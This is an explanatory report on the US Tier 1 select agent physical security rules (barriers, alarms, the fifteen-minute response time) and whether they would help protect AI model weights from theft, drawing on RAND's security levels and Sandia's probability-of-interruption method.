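# Tier 1 Physical Security Rules and Response Times Applied to AI Model Weights

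## What are Tier 1 select agents and model weights?

Tier 1 select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the United States government considers most dangerous if misused. They include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Federal regulations require any laboratory that holds one to keep it behind at least three physical barriers, to install an alarm system, and to have either responders who arrive within fifteen minutes or barriers that hold until responders arrive. Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. They are stored as computer files, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without its developer's permission or supervision. Although Tier 1 agents and model weights are physically very different, the theft of either could cause large-scale harm, so it is reasonable to ask whether the rules for guarding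 Tier 1 agents would also help to guard model weights.

### The select agent list

A select agent is a biological agent or toxin that the government has found could pose a severe threat to human and animal health, to plant health, or to animal and plant products. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* currently has 63 entries. Most are viruses and bacteria, but the list also includes a few organisms that attack crops and some purified toxins, such as ricin.

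The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), acting for the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Their authority comes from a 2002 Act on public health security and bioterrorism. According to the Federal Register (2024), APHIS handles agents that threaten animals or plants, CDC handles those that threaten people, and both regulate the eight "overlap" agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, that endanger both people and livestock. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, 53 of them jointly.

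Every registered laboratory must write a security plan that matches its protection to the risks at its own site. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* (2012) helps laboratories write one. The program reserves the Tier 1 label for agents that "pose the greatest risk through misuse", and laboratories that hold these agents have additional duties.

Fifteen of the 63 entries on the select agent list are Tier 1. They include the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularaemia, the smallpox, Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses, and botulinum neurotoxin and the bacteria that produce it. Two others, the foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest viruses, endanger cattle but pose little danger to people. None of the six plant agents is in Tier 1. Tier 1 status can also differ between strains of one species. The Pasteur strain of the anthrax bacterium, for example, is a select agent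 but not a Tier 1 agent.

The government can revise the list by issuing a rule. In 2020 Tier 1 had fourteen entries. The Department of Health and Human Services added Nipah virus in a rule published in the Federal Register in December 2024 that took effect on 16 January 2025. The department had also proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but it kept them there after public comment.

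For these fifteen agents, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, control entry more tightly, and add barriers. Laboratories must meet further requirements for smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest.

### What model weights are and where copies sit

A large AI model turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them on thousands of specialised chips until the outputs are good.

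Most of what a developer spends on a model therefore goes into producing those numbers. That is largely why RAND (2024), an American research organisation, made weights the sole subject of its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Later work on the topic has adopted the report's vocabulary. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the files avoids the training cost but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the files. These prices are for an older generation of models, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using it would remain wide even if the figures changed considerably.

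RAND estimates that a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time, is terabytes in size, and expects that to grow. The evidence for this estimate is thin because developers rarely publish sizes, and for GPT-4 RAND relied on a 2023 interview with George Hotz of Tiny Corp. Simple arithmetic supports the order of magnitude, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That much data would be hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

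One model usually exists in many copies. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect weights:

- training
- research on trained models
- the company's own internal use
- the public service that customers reach over the internet
- installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises

In each of them, the files are kept on storage servers, and while the model is running, the weights are also in the chips' memory. Backups add more copies. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company or lets a customer host the model, some copies are in buildings the developer does not control.

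In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to scale the practice back. RAND counts additional, less secure copies as a separate route for an attacker, so a company can protect its main store thoroughly and still lose the weights through a neglected copy.

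Even so, weights are easier to locate and contain than most of what an AI company wants to keep secret. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with the techniques behind AI models, or "algorithmic insights", which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can escape in a casual conversation. Weights are files in well-defined locations, and nobody could memorise them. In this respect they are more like a vial of pathogen than a trade secret, which gives the comparison with pathogen rules some basis.

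### Stealing a vial and copying a file

To steal a pathogen, someone has to carry material out of a laboratory. An inventory check may reveal a missing vial, though it could miss a thief who took only a drop and left the vial behind. Someone who steals a model can copy the weight files, which leaves the originals in place and the model running as usual, so counting the files would not reveal the theft. The developer can learn of it only from records of who read the data or what left the network, or because the model turns up somewhere else.

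A thief also needs much less of a pathogen than of a model. Bacteria multiply and viruses can be propagated in cells, so a person with the right skills and equipment can produce more from a tiny sample, and a laboratory has to guard even the smallest amount. (Botulinum toxin is an exception among the Tier 1 agents because it is a chemical and does not reproduce, although the bacteria that make it do.) A model's layers work in sequence, each on the output of the one before, so a file with half of them missing is of little use. A thief can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality, but still has to obtain some version of nearly all of it. RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender, on the grounds that large files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

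Keeping a model in service makes its weights harder to isolate. A laboratory can leave a vial in a locked freezer for years, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights loaded on chips that respond to requests from the internet all day. RAND identifies this as a serious constraint on how far commercial developers can isolate the weights. The developer has to send out the model's answers without releasing its weights, and both are data on the same machines.

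### Attackers and security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should defeat it. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales but call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new set for algorithmic insights. SL1 to SL5 are still the more common names.

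| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2: likely to thwart most such efforts |
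| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to thwart criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to thwart most standard operations of this kind |
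| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The protection claimed in the table weakens from "likely" at SL1 to "could plausibly be claimed" at SL5, and RAND chose this wording carefully. The ratings behind the levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 techniques that could help someone steal weights, and estimated on a five-point scale how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then placed defences against each technique in the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using it.

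The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. So the lower rows are fairly settled practice, while the upper rows are informed guesses about what would stop a state.

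No company publishes its security level. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. The estimate is more than a year old, but she was well placed to make it because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about forty people that wants American AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5.

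RAND's classes also suggest where physical security starts to matter. The outside attackers described in OC1 to OC3 are specialists in information security. OC4 is the first class whose team is described as including people experienced in physical operations. An insider appears earlier, at OC3, but doesn't need to break in.

### Two kinds of thief

The Tier 1 rule is about people entering rooms. Its barriers slow people down, its alarm system reports that someone has entered, and its fifteen-minute response time is how long guards or police take to get there. The usual fear for model weights is that a thief who never enters the room, and may be in another country, will copy the files through the network connections the model needs to operate.

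No known US statute or regulation extends the Tier 1 rule to model weights. The select agent regulations cover biological agents and toxins. The closest they come to covering information is genetic material that someone could use to produce an infectious virus, which is still a physical substance. RAND's security levels have no legal force either. RAND describes them as benchmarks and explicitly not as a compliance regime. Whether the Tier 1 rule is worth applying to weights depends on how much of the risk comes from physical intrusion, and on whether guards who arrive in fifteen minutes could reduce the other risks.

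## What does the Tier 1 rule require of a building and its guards?

The Tier 1 rule is paragraph (f) of a federal regulation on laboratory security. It adds to the duties of every registered laboratory, such as writing a security plan, locking freezers and recording who enters. The current text is in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules. Most of it dates from October 2012, when CDC created the Tier 1 category. APHIS (2012) issued a parallel rule for its own agents. Title 9 of the federal code, which covers animal diseases, and title 42, which covers public health, now set out the physical requirements in subparagraph (f)(4), in almost identical wording. Title 7, which covers plant agents, marks paragraph (f) "Reserved" because no plant agent is in Tier 1.

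Several of the eight clauses in subparagraph (f)(4) require the laboratory to write procedures without specifying what those procedures should be, so two laboratories can comply in quite different ways.

### Who may enter

Clause (i) limits access to a Tier 1 agent to people who have passed three checks. First, the Attorney General carries out a background check, called a security risk assessment. The Secretary of Health and Human Services or the head of APHIS must then approve the person, for three years at most. People need this federal approval for access to any select agent, not just those in Tier 1. Finally, the laboratory does its own suitability assessment, which it must keep up to date, partly by having staff report problems in themselves and their colleagues.

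Under the regulation, people have access to an agent if they possess it or could get hold of it, even if they never handle it. Federal Select Agent Program guidance requires approval for everyone with access to a mechanical key to the laboratory. If the room has no alarm system, the requirement also covers holders of the building's master key and any in-house locksmith who could cut a key and identify the door it opens. A person who only watches camera feeds and could never reach the agent does not need approval, according to the program's *FAQ*. The program also requires approval for information technology staff only if they could reach the agent.

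Cleaners, repair workers and other people without approval need an escort if they could reach an agent. Paragraph (d)(2) imposes this duty for all select agents, not just Tier 1. An approved person must accompany the visitor continuously. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's interpretation, the escort may do no other work while escorting and must act as a physical barrier between the visitor and the agent, and the visitor may not have access to the agent even with the escort there. The laboratory must log the visitor's name, the escort's name and the time of entry. Tier 1 status in effect reduces the number of possible escorts, because an escort who could reach a Tier 1 agent has access to it and so must also have passed the suitability assessment.

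Paragraph (d) also gives laboratories some freedom. They may replace its requirements, including the escort, with measures that achieve "an equivalent or greater level of security". For cleaning and repairs, the program suggests several arrangements:

- using only approved staff
- providing an escort
- putting an extra lock or a tamper alarm between the worker and the agent
- moving the agent to another registered room first

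The program does not accept a camera as a substitute for an escort. Paragraph (f) has no provision for equivalent measures, so a Tier 1 laboratory can choose what kind of third barrier to install but cannot replace the barrier with another measure.

Clause (ii) limits entry outside normal business hours to people whom the Responsible Official or a designee has specifically approved. The Responsible Official is the person each laboratory appoints to ensure that it complies with the regulations. The program notes that the clause still allows night work, which some animal studies need, and suggests that a laboratory could require at least two people to be present. Clause (iii) requires procedures for visitors, their belongings and their vehicles at entrances and exits, and leaves the details to the site's risk assessment.

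### Three barriers

Clause (iv) requires at least three security barriers, each adding to the delay in reaching the agent. The laboratory must monitor one of them so that it can detect anyone bypassing the access controls, deliberately or by accident, at any hour and in any weather. The last barrier must admit only people with federal approval.

When CDC first proposed this clause, commenters asked what a barrier was and questioned whether "delay" was the right word. CDC's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), kept the idea of delay and defined a barrier as a physical structure designed to prevent unauthorised people from entering. Other commenters objected to the expense, but CDC did not expect laboratories that already held these agents to need to spend much more.

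Cameras, lights and alarms don't meet the definition of a barrier because they can't stop anyone. The program doesn't count a card reader either, because it interprets the locked door as the barrier and the reader as a way of controlling the door. A camera or regular checks of the card reader's log can provide the monitoring that clause (iv) requires for one barrier.

The program's guidance gives seven examples of acceptable layouts. In one, staff need a card to enter the building and a card with more limited permissions to enter the room, and the freezer has a biometric lock. Another has a guard or a perimeter fence, then a card-controlled floor, then a locked container whose keys the laboratory strictly controls. A third example has no lock on the freezer, and its last barrier is restricted card access to the registered space, meaning the rooms that the laboratory has listed with the government.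 Most of the seven rely on card readers like those already in many office buildings.

The last barrier can change during the day. While staff are working with a Tier 1 agent, the last barrier is usually the door to the laboratory suite, and everyone inside who can reach the agent must have passed the suitability assessment. Once the agent is back in a locked freezer, the last barrier is usually the freezer's lock, so colleagues who work in the room but cannot open the freezer do not need the assessment. A laboratory can therefore use the same room for Tier 1 and less dangerous agents, either by keeping the Tier 1 material locked up or by working with it at separate times.

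The program also counts people as a barrier while they are physically present, if they have been trained to recognise suspicious behaviour and know how to respond, for example by calling security. A scientist working in the lab can therefore be one of the three barriers. This is a generous interpretation of "physical structure", and it appears only in the guidance, which lacks the force of the regulation.

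Every entrance must be secure, including emergency exits, which could, for example, have no outside handle. Clause (vii) also requires the laboratory to have procedures to keep the space secure if a power cut disables its electronic access controls. CDC originally proposed requiring back-up power, but after comments it required back-up procedures instead. The program expects three barriers to remain in place until the power returns. A laboratory can achieve this with locks that stay locked without electricity, guards at the doors, or generators or batteries. Doors may still open from the inside during a power cut, as long as nobody can open them from outside.

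### The alarm and the people who monitor it

Clause (v) requires an alarm system in all registered space, or in the areas that "reasonably afford access" to it, unless people are physically present. The program interprets "reasonably afford access" to cover any entrance that someone could get through without breaking anything, such as an unused door or an emergency exit with a handle. An exit that opens only from the inside does not count.

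Laboratories can choose among several kinds of sensor, and the program's guidance covers heat-based motion detectors, switches that trigger when a door or window opens, glass-break sensors, and acoustic devices. According to the guidance, some sensors are a poor match for certain places, such as an acoustic sensor in an animal room or a glass-break sensor where severe storms are frequent.

Because occupied rooms are exempt, a laboratory may have no alarm protection during working hours and depend on its staff to notice and report an intruder. The regulation allows for this, since the response time is measured from a report of a security incident just as it is from an alarm.

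Under clause (vi), whoever monitors the alarm must be able to evaluate and interpret it and alert the responders. Commenters asked CDC to explain this requirement, but CDC considered the terms self-explanatory and left the clause essentially unchanged. The monitors may be the laboratory's own staff, a contracted alarm company or the local police. The Federal Select Agent Program warns that police may not take an alarm seriously after many false ones, and it encourages laboratories to explain to them what a theft could lead to. A separate incident response provision requires every Tier 1 laboratory to plan for the alarm system failing.

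### Fifteen minutes, or barriers that hold

Clause (viii) gives the laboratory two ways to comply. Under option A, it must determine that the response time of its security force or the local police "will not exceed 15 minutes". Under option B, it must provide barriers "sufficient to delay unauthorized access until the response force arrives". For both options, the response time runs from the alarm or the report of an incident until responders reach the first security barrier.

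In the sample layouts, the first barrier is usually the door of the building or a perimeter fence, so responders who have reached it may still have to find and get to the laboratory. If the police reach the fence in fourteen minutes, the laboratory meets option A even if an intruder would need only six minutes to get to the freezer. Option A doesn't require the barriers to hold for any particular time, although the laboratory must still have a security plan that is sufficient to prevent theft, as it must for every select agent. Option B requires the barriers to hold until responders arrive, but the regulation measures arrival at the first barrier there too. On a literal reading, the barriers have to hold only until responders reach the edge of the protected area.

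CDC originally proposed a flat fifteen-minute limit, which it took from Defense Department and Homeland Security standards for high-value assets and checked against laboratories' own response plans. Commenters asked whether a laboratory would face a penalty if the police arrived late. CDC did not answer directly. It kept fifteen minutes as a "goal" and added option B so that laboratories could design their security around the best response time achievable in their area.

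The regulation and the program's FAQ both give the two options, but readers of the program's Tier 1 guidance page could easily miss option B. On that page, last reviewed in August 2020, the program states that the response time "must not exceed 15 minutes" and doesn't mention the alternative. The program uses "must" in its guidance for legal requirements, so the sentence looks like a statement of the law. The page also describes how local police can help a laboratory estimate how long its barriers would delay an intruder where a quick response is difficult. A laboratory would need that information for option B.

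The responders must be able to interrupt a threat. They can be unarmed guards, armed guards or police, though the program prefers police. To work out the response time, the program suggests asking the responders how long they typically take, comparing that with the delay the barriers provide, and holding an exercise with them. It also advises, but does not require, laboratories to consider how a hurricane or blizzard would affect the response.

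### Drills and inspections

Paragraph (h) requires the laboratory to review its security plan and test it with a drill or exercise at least once a year. The laboratory must record how the drill tested the plan, what problems it found and corrected, and which staff took part. The incident response plan has its own yearly drill. Paragraph (h) does not require the police to take part or anyone to time their arrival, so a laboratory that relies on option A may have only the police's own estimate of how quickly they would come.

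The government checks compliance through inspections, which it can carry out without notice. Inspectors have a security checklist from the Federal Select Agent Program that covers the regulation provision by provision, with each marked "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The Responsible Official must also ensure that each registered space is inspected internally every year. The program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* suggests checking that the right number of barriers are working and that nobody has followed a colleague through a door without using their own card. If a laboratory doesn't meet the requirements, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, and the laboratory must then stop all work with the agents covered by the order.

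### Stricter rules for four viruses

For foot-and-mouth disease virus, rinderpest virus and the two smallpox viruses, variola major and variola minor, subparagraph (f)(5) adds requirements to all those in (f)(4).

| Requirement | Other Tier 1 agents | Foot-and-mouth and rinderpest | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | At least three | At least four, including a perimeter fence or equivalent with constant monitoring | At least four, including a perimeter fence |
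| Responders | Guards or police, armed or unarmed, who may be off site | Armed guards on site at all times, with a roving patrol | Trained and equipped guards on site at all times |
| Response time | 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until responders arrive | 5 minutes | No further limit beyond the general Tier 1 clause |
| Cameras | Not required | Constant monitoring and recording | Monitored cameras covering storage locations |

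Laboratories with foot-and-mouth or rinderpest virus must meet the five-minute limit even if they have stronger barriers. They also need a satellite-tracked transport vehicle that can serve as a containment vehicle.

The smallpox list is longer, with fourteen items, and emphasises constant supervision more than speed. Anyone with independent, unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret security clearance. Staff who enter the laboratory after hours must notify security before entering and when leaving. Alarms must sound in an on-site operations centre that is staffed at all times, and long-term stocks must be kept in tamper-evident storage. Guards must be able to stop the threats identified in the site's risk assessment, but the smallpox rules don't explicitly require them to carry weapons.

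### The information-security clause

The regulation also covers computers, in paragraph (c)(9), which applies to all select agents. A laboratory's security plan must:

- isolate the systems that manage the laboratory's security from outside connections, or allow only authorised users to connect
- give each user access only to the information, files and equipment that their role requires
- protect the systems that control entry or hold required records against malicious code
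- keep software updated
- have back-up measures in case access controls, cameras or record systems stop working

The clause is meant to protect the agents. When CDC proposed it, commenters worried that the government would treat access to information about an agent as access to the agent. CDC replied that it did not intend to regulate experimental data or research results, and it rewrote the clause to focus on access to registered spaces and on records about the agents. The program's FAQ confirms that laboratories may release information as long as it would not help an unauthorised person get hold of an agent, but strongly encourages them not to disclose the location or quantity of their agents or personal information about researchers.

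The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) concentrates on inventory access logs, passwords, security plans, entry records and lists of approved staff. Its technical expectations are modest. A laboratory may physically disconnect its security network from the internet, use an encrypted connection, or use a separate section of a larger network. The program considers common antivirus software sufficient for most laboratories, and the firewall included with Microsoft's software is typically enough. The FAQ sets no minimum encryption strength and leaves that to each organisation's policy.

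The program's guidance recommends that laboratories lock flash drives and disks containing information about their agents in a secure cabinet, as they would paper copies, because people can easily hide these items and carry them past physical security. Under paragraph (d)(7), staff must immediately report the loss of any computer or storage device with information that could help someone gain access to an agent.

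In one FAQ answer, the program applies the Tier 1 response requirement to information that would give someone access to a Tier 1 agent. The laboratory must arrange for responders to arrive within fifteen minutes or have barriers that delay the intruder until they do. The time is again measured from the alarm or report to the responders' arrival at the first security barrier. This makes sense for something like a written list of door codes in a locked office, where an intruder has to enter a room to get it and guards can come to the door. The program does not explain how a laboratory would apply the requirement if someone read the same list over a network. The answer also goes further than clause (viii), which covers the theft and release of agents and toxins and does not mention information.

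## How do barriers, alarms and guards work together, and do they keep pathogens safe?

The Tier 1 rule limits how long guards may take to arrive, but that limit is of little use unless the laboratory also knows how long a thief would need. Engineers who protect nuclear material and other high-value targets therefore plan sensors, barriers and guards together. The sensors detect an intruder, and the barriers slow the intruder down to give the guards time to arrive. The Federal Select Agent Program gives laboratories the same advice for all select agents, not just those in Tier 1. According to its guidance on access control, a successful security plan leaves enough time between detection and the end of an attack for responders to arrive.

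### Delay counts only after the alarm

Responders can stop a theft if the delay that remains when the alarm sounds is longer than their response time. Delay before the alarm does not help them. Suppose a steel door takes ten minutes to cut through, and the only sensor is a switch that triggers when the door opens. The guards set off only after the intruder has cut through the door. A sensor that detected vibrations when the cutting began would give them those ten minutes to travel.

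The program's FAQ suggests that an alarm system may do more good than additional barriers and locks, which can only delay an intruder further. This is true of a laboratory with strong doors and no early warning. But if the alarm already sounds at the outer door and the police are half an hour away, the laboratory needs to delay intruders longer.

A thief will probably choose the easiest way in, so the delay that matters is the one on the quickest route. The program therefore recommends "balanced" protection, with windows and emergency exits as secure as the main entrance.

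Laboratories have some choice about where along a thief's route they detect an intrusion. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), the counterpart to CDC's final rule, explains that the department originally proposed that laboratories monitor their barriers generally and that each barrier differ from the one before. The final text requires a laboratory to monitor only one barrier. If the only sensors are in the registered rooms and at their entrances, the building's front door can count as one of the three barriers but gives the guards no extra time, because the thief passes through it before the alarm sounds.

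The exemption for occupied rooms also affects detection. One commenter told APHIS that a laboratory could avoid installing an alarm system by pointing to a janitor who was there after hours, and suggested that only the usual approved staff should count as occupants. APHIS disagreed because a laboratory was unlikely to be occupied at all hours and would still have its other physical measures and trained staff. This addresses the concern that laboratories would never install an alarm, but not the periods when a cleaner is the only person in the room. Detection then depends on whether the cleaner notices an intruder and calls someone.

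### The probability of interruption

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a simple way of estimating whether guards will arrive in time. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked there, explains it in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. The result is the probability of interruption, meaning the chance that responders reach the intruder before the intruder finishes:

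P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(response in time)

P(detection) is the chance that a sensor picks up the intruder. P(communication) is the chance that the alarm reaches the responders and someone recognises it as real. P(response in time) is the chance that the responders arrive before the remaining delay runs out. Because the three are multiplied, the probability of interruption can't be higher than the lowest of them. If the police ignore half the alarms from a building, that probability can't exceed one half, however good the building's doors are.

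Most sites have several sensors along a route. A later sensor helps only if the earlier ones have missed the intruder, so its contribution is the chance that they all missed, multiplied by its own three probabilities. Sensors close to the target usually contribute little because little delay is left after them. Garcia uses the term "critical detection point" for the last place on the route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Sensors beyond it may help to identify the intruder, but the guards will probably arrive too late.

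A security system's probability of effectiveness is the probability that responders interrupt a thief multiplied by the probability that they then win the confrontation. In its full security guidance, the Federal Select Agent Program describes this figure as a common way to express how vulnerable a laboratory is. It doesn't require laboratories to calculate it, and it accepts any assessment that accurately relates threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Since the Tier 1 rule allows unarmed guards, a laboratory could have a high probability of interruption and a much lower chance of stopping an armed group.

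These estimates depend on who the intruder is. A locked door might hold for an hour against someone with a screwdriver but only seconds against someone with explosives. Security planners therefore start with a "design basis threat", a profile of the adversary's type, numbers and capabilities. The program says this kind of analysis is most common in federal and state facilities, so many university and commercial laboratories probably estimate their delay times less formally.

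### A worked example

In this invented example, a thief breaks into a laboratory building at night, and the alarm sounds as the outer door opens. The thief takes 8 minutes to get through the inner doors and into the freezer, and 3 more to leave with a vial. Guards reach the outer door 14 minutes after the alarm, 3 minutes after the thief has left.

This laboratory meets the Tier 1 response requirement under option A because its guards arrive in 14 minutes, within the 15-minute limit. It would fail under option B, which requires barriers to delay access until responders arrive, because its barriers hold for only 8 minutes.

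The table shows what different changes would do. All times are in minutes after the alarm.

| Change to the site | Thief reaches the vial | Thief leaves the building | Guards arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 14 | Thief escapes |
| Inner barriers hold 4 minutes longer | 12 | 15 | 14 | Guards catch the thief leaving |
| Inner barriers hold 7 minutes longer | 15 | 18 | 14 | Guards arrive before the thief reaches the vial |
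| A fence sensor sounds 4 minutes before the thief gets to the outer door | 12 | 15 | 14 | Guards catch the thief leaving |
| Guards take 10 minutes | 8 | 11 | 10 | Guards catch the thief leaving |
| Guards take 7 minutes | 8 | 11 | 7 | Guards arrive before the thief reaches the vial |
| The only alarm is on the laboratory door, 2 minutes from the vial | 2 | 5 | 14 | Thief escapes with 9 minutes to spare |

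Delaying a thief by four more minutes has the same effect as detecting the thief four minutes earlier, so a laboratory could choose whichever is cheaper. A stronger door is mostly a one-off cost. A fence sensor may bring more false alarms from animals and weather, and guards close enough to arrive in seven minutes are a yearly cost. The last row has the same doors and guards as the first, and the thief has a much easier time only because the alarm sounds later.

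When the guards arrive before the thief reaches the vial, they have only a minute to spare. They would still have to get from the outer door to the laboratory. The Tier 1 rule doesn't count that time, but a planner using the Sandia method would add it to the response time.

The table also treats every time as exact, although thieves and guards are both unpredictable. Suppose each time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average. At the original site, the guards would then arrive before the thief left in about 29 per cent of attempts, because some thieves would be slow and some guards quick. Delaying the thief by 4 more minutes would raise this to only about 56 per cent, since the guards would arrive, on average, one minute before the thief left.

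Suppose also that the sensor detects 90 per cent of intruders and that 95 per cent of real alarms get through to the guards. The probability of interruption is then about 25 per cent at the original site and 48 per cent with the extra delay. Guards who took 5 minutes, the limit for laboratories with foot-and-mouth virus, would raise it to about 81 per cent. Even guards who arrived instantly could not raise it above 85.5 per cent, so a laboratory with a 5-minute response would gain more by improving the sensor or the monitoring. A second sensor on the laboratory door, where the thief is 5 minutes from escape, would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the original 25 per cent.

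### Stopping a thief before contact or on the way out

Guards can usually protect a vial by catching the thief on the way out and taking it back, provided they search carefully enough to find something so small. Security engineers call this approach containment. A stricter approach, denial, keeps intruders from reaching the target at all. Guards at nuclear sites need denial against saboteurs, who can do their damage as soon as they reach the equipment, without needing to escape.

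Some attacks on a pathogen laboratory also call for denial. Option B covers intentional release as well as theft, and an intruder who wants to release an agent inside the laboratory only has to reach it, so catching them on the way out would be too late. In the example, containment requires just over 3 more minutes of delay and denial requires just over 6.

An asset that someone can copy and transmit from inside the building also needs denial. If a spy photographs a secret document and sends out the picture, guards at the exit can arrest the spy but can't recover the picture. The same is true of model weights if the thief can send them out from inside. A thief who copies them to a portable drive has to finish copying and then carry the drive past the guards, so the copying time would count as delay.

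### Where the fifteen minutes came from

Like CDC, APHIS cited Defense Department and Homeland Security standards and laboratories' own response plans as grounds for the fifteen-minute figure. The Federal Select Agent Program credits only the Defense Department in its Tier 1 guidance. None of the three identifies the Defense Department document.

The Department of Defense's instruction on these agents, *Minimum Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2006), followed a 2004 directive and came out six years before the Tier 1 rule, so the figure may have come from there. It may equally have come from a general standard for weapons or other valuable property.

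The only document CDC named as an example was the Department of Homeland Security's Management Directive 11046, which sets standards for "open storage areas", rooms where staff may keep classified information without locking it in a safe. At least part of the precedent for guarding pathogens therefore comes from a rule for guarding information. For its wider guidance, APHIS also drew on a Pentagon manual for planning secure facilities and on Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold especially sensitive classified material.

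These are reasonable grounds for choosing a common figure, especially one that many laboratories could already meet, but neither is an estimate of how long a thief would take to reach a freezer. The figure rules out relying only on police who are an hour away. The precedents don't show that fifteen minutes is fast enough for any particular building, because that depends on how long a thief is delayed after the alarm, which option A doesn't require the laboratory to measure.

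### What laboratories told the government in 2012

The rule followed a July 2010 executive order in which the President told the Department of Health and Human Services to identify the most dangerous agents and explore graded protection for them. CDC and APHIS published their proposals in October 2011 and took comments until January 2012. They issued the final rules on 5 October 2012, and the security provisions took effect on 3 April 2013.

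One commenter asked CDC to measure response time from when someone alerted the response force. The agencies kept the earlier starting point, the alarm or the report of an incident. This choice makes sense under the Sandia model, because a thief keeps working while a monitoring company decides whether an alarm is real.

Another commenter told APHIS that the fifteen-minute limit would be burdensome, unattainable and too expensive. At the commenter's laboratory, an alarm sounded whenever someone held a door open for too long, mostly during working hours. The commenter argued that sending security to every such alarm would waste money and that a laboratory supervisor could investigate instead. APHIS replied that each laboratory should deal with its own false alarms. It added that the rule now let laboratories build the fifteen minutes into their plans or agree on another response time with their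 guards or the police.

APHIS's explanation is looser than the regulation. APHIS suggested that a laboratory could determine a response time through a formal agreement with the police, a conversation with the police or the alarm company, or an exercise with the guards. These methods would show how long responders need, but option B also requires the laboratory to show that its barriers will hold for that long. A laboratory that agreed on forty minutes with its local police but never checked its barriers would have followed APHIS's explanation without meeting the regulation.

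CDC published upper limits on the cost of its rule, assuming that no laboratory already had the measures in question:

- The government would spend an extra $432,000 a year on background checks, because they would be valid for three years instead of five.
- Information security would cost about $2 million a year across 365 registered laboratories, or about $5,500 each.
- Suitability assessments and an occupational health programme for staff with access to Tier 1 agents would cost between $2.8 million and $4.4 million, or between $9,600 and $15,100 for each Tier 1 laboratory.

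The summary has no line for barriers, alarms or guards, which CDC believed Tier 1 laboratories already had. An organisation starting from nothing therefore can't use the estimates to work out what the physical part of the rule would cost.

CDC compared these costs with the harm from the 2001 attacks in which someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Postal Service lost $2 billion in revenue, and cleaning its buildings and buying equipment to sanitise mail cost $3 billion. Decontaminating one Senate office building cost more than $23 million. CDC concluded that the benefits of stronger safeguards greatly exceeded the costs. By these figures, preventing even one such attack would save many times what the rule costs. But the comparison also depends on how much the rule would reduce the chance of an attack, which CDC's summary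 doesn't estimate.

### Thefts, losses and releases

Registered laboratories must report every theft, loss or release of a select agent, and the Federal Select Agent Program publishes annual totals. Most reports are of releases, which include spills, torn gloves and other accidents that may have exposed a worker. Losses are much less common, and some turn out to be mistakes in the records. Thefts are very rare.

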